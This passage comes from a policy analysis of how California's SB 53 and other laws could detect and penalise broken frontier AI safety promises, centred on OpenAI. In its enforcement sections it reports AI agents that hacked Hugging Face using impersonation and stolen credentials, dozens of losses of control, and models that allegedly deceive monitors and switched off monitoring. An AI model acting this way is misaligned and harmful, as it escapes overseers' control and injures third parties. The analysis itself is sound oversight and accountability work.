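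The nonprofits would still have to persuade a judge to halt research at five companies without an agreed test for when it could resume. Arkansas faces the same difficulty in its suit against OpenAI. A narrower claim over a particular broken promise would be easier to win, but it would not achieve the nonprofits' goal of stopping development of the next model.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a federal equivalent of SB 53. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, all of which go beyond holding developers to their statements. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

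Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Even so, it would allow a model to be blocked whether or not its developer had said anything false. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a company could not comply by publishing a careful framework and following it.

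The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models act in unintended ways that harm third parties. Someone harmed by a model could benefit from that rule without having read or relied on any promise. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. OpenAI proposed new safety guidelines for training about four months after publishing its Frontier Governance Framework, so companies' promises could change several times before those measures apply.

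## Detecting and penalising a broken frontier safety promise

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required.

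### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The promise was in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework required special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" level. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put the safeguards in place before the release.

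OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in testing, and its internal experts agreed.

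OpenAI clarified the promise this way only when it needed the clarification. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That casts doubt on OpenAI's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because a model can top a benchmark and still fall short of a fixed threshold.

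To win under SB 53, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the Midas Project's reading of the framework is correct. In an FTC case, a company is responsible for a misleading meaning that reasonable people could take from its words, even if another meaning is true. A California judge might not read a safety framework the way the FTC reads an advertisement. Good faith would not fully protect OpenAI, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers false statements but not a failure to follow a framework. Good faith would probably still reduce the fine, which depends on how serious the violation was.

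A judge could also order OpenAI to retest the model, but by December that would have achieved little because OpenAI had since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a stronger accusation in September. By then OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model and giving it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's safety reports for three releases between June and September mentioned no tiers.

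A missing tier is much easier to prove than a disputed reading of an ambiguous sentence. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework instead, and rated Astra at the highest level for cyberattacks. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, since the reports prove only that it did not publish them. The state could ask for the assessments, and ask why OpenAI left them out of the summaries that SB 53 requires.

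### What California has done

California had not announced any action over either allegation by early December. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

California did act on the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on November 16, less than four months after the disclosure, compared with about two years for the FTC's case against NGL.

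California's lawsuit against OpenAI seems to be the closest any government has come to penalising a broken frontier safety promise. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

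However, California sued under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53, and some of its claims do not depend on a false statement by OpenAI. Vinyas (2026) notes in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the state also counts the AI agents' impersonation and use of stolen credentials as fraudulent acts by OpenAI. California could therefore win without showing that a safety framework binds the company that wrote it.

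### Who could notice a breach

SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify that companies follow their frameworks. ARI complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rely on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, but the first year's experience supports its complaint.

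The Midas Project built both of its allegations largely on OpenAI's own publications. Readers of those publications can notice a missing tier, but they can't tell whether the company ran a test badly. Developers may also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full account of how a company guards its models would help someone steal them, but outsiders can't check whether a developer has kept a promise that it redacted.

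*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on what they publish, using a detailed rubric based on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies scoring zero.

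These scores measure disclosure more than compliance. A company would get zero if it guarded its weights well but published nothing about it, and would score well if it described its precautions in detail but ignored them. OpenAI had the highest score and has since faced the most prominent accusations, perhaps partly because it gave its critics more to check.

Outside evaluators can rerun a company's tests instead of trusting its account of them. They usually need the developer's permission to test a model before release, and they may need a version of it without safeguards. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing result might worry about losing access to the next model, as the certifiers of children's apps had to worry about losing fees. Anyone can test a model without permission once it is public, as researchers did with Instagram's safety features.

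A public tracker could go further by testing many companies' models in the same way. It would be most useful to regulators if it ran the tests named in the companies' frameworks on every new model. For example, it could check whether each new Grok model lied less than half the time on the MASK test, as xAI promised in 2025.

Employees are in the best position to know whether a company skipped a test or overruled the people who ran it. SB 53 protects some employees who report violations. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term". This is an alarming prediction, but it does not identify a promise that the company broke.

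Incident reports might expose the most serious failures, but the law sets a high threshold for reporting. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify. The attack was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) warns that future incidents may not be. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

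California's attorney general can demand information that no incident report contains, but he may not get it quickly. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He complains that the company refused to give details of all these incidents and answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. His office also needs people who can understand a full answer. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

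*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53's basic design. Companies know the most about their models, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and publish evidence that the government can check. For now, California relies more on trust than on verification, and the report accepts that the state needs better evaluation and must ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

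### Comparison with the children's cases

Regulators usually learned about problems with children's apps from people who were upset. A mother whose son receives threats knows that something is wrong, even if she can't tell which safeguard failed. If an AI developer skips a test for biological weapons risk and nobody builds such a weapon, there is no victim to complain. Nobody has publicly linked GPT-5.3-Codex's release to any harm, so the Midas Project could point only to a discrepancy between two texts.

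Some frontier failures have victims. Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack days after it happened. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed jointly with Public Citizen and two other groups, lists other incidents, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A database's owner can notice an intruder but may not know which company's model it was, or whether that company had broken a promise about testing.

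An AI model may also mislead the people testing it. Instagram's block on messages from strangers, by contrast, works the same way on a researcher's test account as on anyone else's. California alleges that some of OpenAI's models hide their misbehavior and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to switch off monitoring. A test that finds nothing wrong is weaker evidence if the model can hide what the test was looking for.

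In other ways, frontier promises are easier to check. A framework is a dated document, and a large developer in California must publish any material change to it. The best frameworks specify a threshold and what the company will do when a model reaches it. New Mexico had to persuade a jury that Meta's general reassurances about safety misled parents, whereas a regulator can read one report to check whether OpenAI published a tier. Testers can also ask a model the same question thousands of times without waiting for a child to get hurt.

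A written threshold helps only if someone can measure the ability it describes. OpenAI read its framework as making long-range autonomy an important threshold, but had no definitive test for it. Developers should say in advance which test they will use and what result would cross the threshold. Otherwise they will have to interpret the threshold just when they most want to release the model.

### Penalties compared with revenue

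SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, $1 million is about eight minutes' revenue. Neither of the Midas Project's allegations concerns Anthropic, but the company's revenue gives a sense of a leading developer's scale.

The table compares SB 53 with two consumer protection laws that states have used against OpenAI. The Florida figure comes from PPC Land, and the figure for California's Unfair Competition Law comes from Vinyas.

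| Law | Maximum penalty per violation | Violations needed to equal one day of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | About 185 |
| Florida's consumer protection law | $10,000 | About 18,500 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 | About 74,000 |

SB 53 may be the weakest law in practice, although it looks the toughest, because of how courts are likely to count violations. If a judge counted every missing tier separately, OpenAI's three releases with four categories each would amount to 12 violations and a maximum penalty of $12 million, or about an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California could try to count each person the company misled as a violation, as New Mexico did with Meta. A million misled Californians would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. The state would still have to prove that the statements were likely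 to deceive those people, most of whom have probably never heard of a frontier safety framework.

A $1 million fine is also small compared with what a developer could gain by skipping a test. Suppose skipping one lets a company with Anthropic's revenue release a model a week earlier, and the new model raises that week's revenue by 1 percent, or $13 million. Even if only a tenth of that is profit, the company gains $1.3 million, more than the maximum fine for one violation. If it has a 30 percent chance of being fined, the fine would need to exceed about $4.3 million to make skipping the test unprofitable.

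The company might also lose customers if the public found out, and California wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state is challenging. But SB 53's fine itself is almost no financial deterrent to the largest developers.

### Remedies that could work

The obvious remedy for a skipped test is to make the company run it. A judge could order OpenAI to have an outside evaluator assess its newest model for loss of control and publish the result. The judge wouldn't need to decide what counts as safe, because OpenAI has already chosen the categories and tiers. Arkansas has no comparable standard to offer in its suit.

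SB 53's penalty provision covers only fines, so California would probably have to seek this order under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful practices. The order should apply to whatever model the company is selling when the case ends, because the one that prompted the lawsuit may be obsolete by then.

A judge could also bar the company from selling the model until it passes the test. A company with Anthropic's revenue would lose more than $18 million a day if a pause cut its sales by a tenth, so the threat of a pause would deter far more than the fine. A pause would also hurt customers who had built products around the model and done nothing wrong, and it would not prevent accidents inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released.

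A pause is also useful only if it comes in time. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, thought California's lawsuit would probably move too slowly to have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies before trial. The state would then have to show early that it was likely to win. A missing document would be much better evidence of that than a disputed judgment about autonomy.

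An outside monitor would suit a company that releases a new model every few months. The judge found New Mexico's request for one at Meta too vague, but a safety framework would solve much of that problem. The monitor could ask for evidence that the company had kept each promise in the framework, then compare that evidence with what the company told the public. An order should require this comparison, which Meta's settlement leaves out of its audits. The monitor would need access to unreleased models and their logs, so developers would have legitimate worries about leaks.

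The order should also bind anyone who buys the company or its models. Otherwise a sale could end the duty, as the states feared when Character.AI went bankrupt. A government has the most bargaining power when a company needs its approval. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" after OpenAI restructured. Those words alone would be very hard to enforce. A stronger condition would require a buyer to keep the existing framework until an outside reviewer had examined the replacement. No order can do much about a stolen model or one whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

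### Why a fine comes too late for a catastrophe

SB 53's maximum fine is a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that can make an incident catastrophic under the law. A larger fine would help, but only up to what the company could pay.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million. If taking the risk would earn it $200 million, it would profit on average, even if a court were certain to take everything it had after a disaster. NGL's subscribers could get their money back, but the victims of such a disaster would recover at most a tenth of their losses, and no payment could reverse the deaths.

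A regulator therefore has to act on the skipped test before anything has gone wrong. Enforcing a stated safeguard allows this, because the state can prove that a company broke its promise without waiting for anyone to be harmed. The politics are harder, because a prosecutor will find it easier to explain a case involving a grieving family than one based on a table missing from a safety report.

### Would heavier penalties make developers publish less?

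The best argument against large penalties is that they would fall mainly on the companies that publish the most. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI over its risk tiers only because OpenAI had created the tiers and then published detailed reports that omitted them. OpenAI also told the attorney general about the 80 losses of control, and he then cited the number in his lawsuit. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to promise little, count few incidents and volunteer no information.

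SB 53's publication duties limit this, but leave much of the detail to the company. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that under the law a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. A developer that feared a $100 million fine could replace four categories and three tiers with a promise to assess each model "as appropriate". It would have to publish the change and give a reason, but it would then have almost no specific commitments left to break.

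The size of the fine therefore matters less than the conduct it punishes. A state could set a minimum level of detail for safety promises, so that developers could not avoid liability by being vague. It could then fine a developer much more for hiding a failed test than for reporting one, and reduce the penalty for a company that reports its own breach, as Ofcom did for TikTok. Under those rules, a company that found it had forgotten its risk tiers would save money by saying so. A developer that honestly reported a dangerous test result would not be fined for the report, though it might still have to delay the model.
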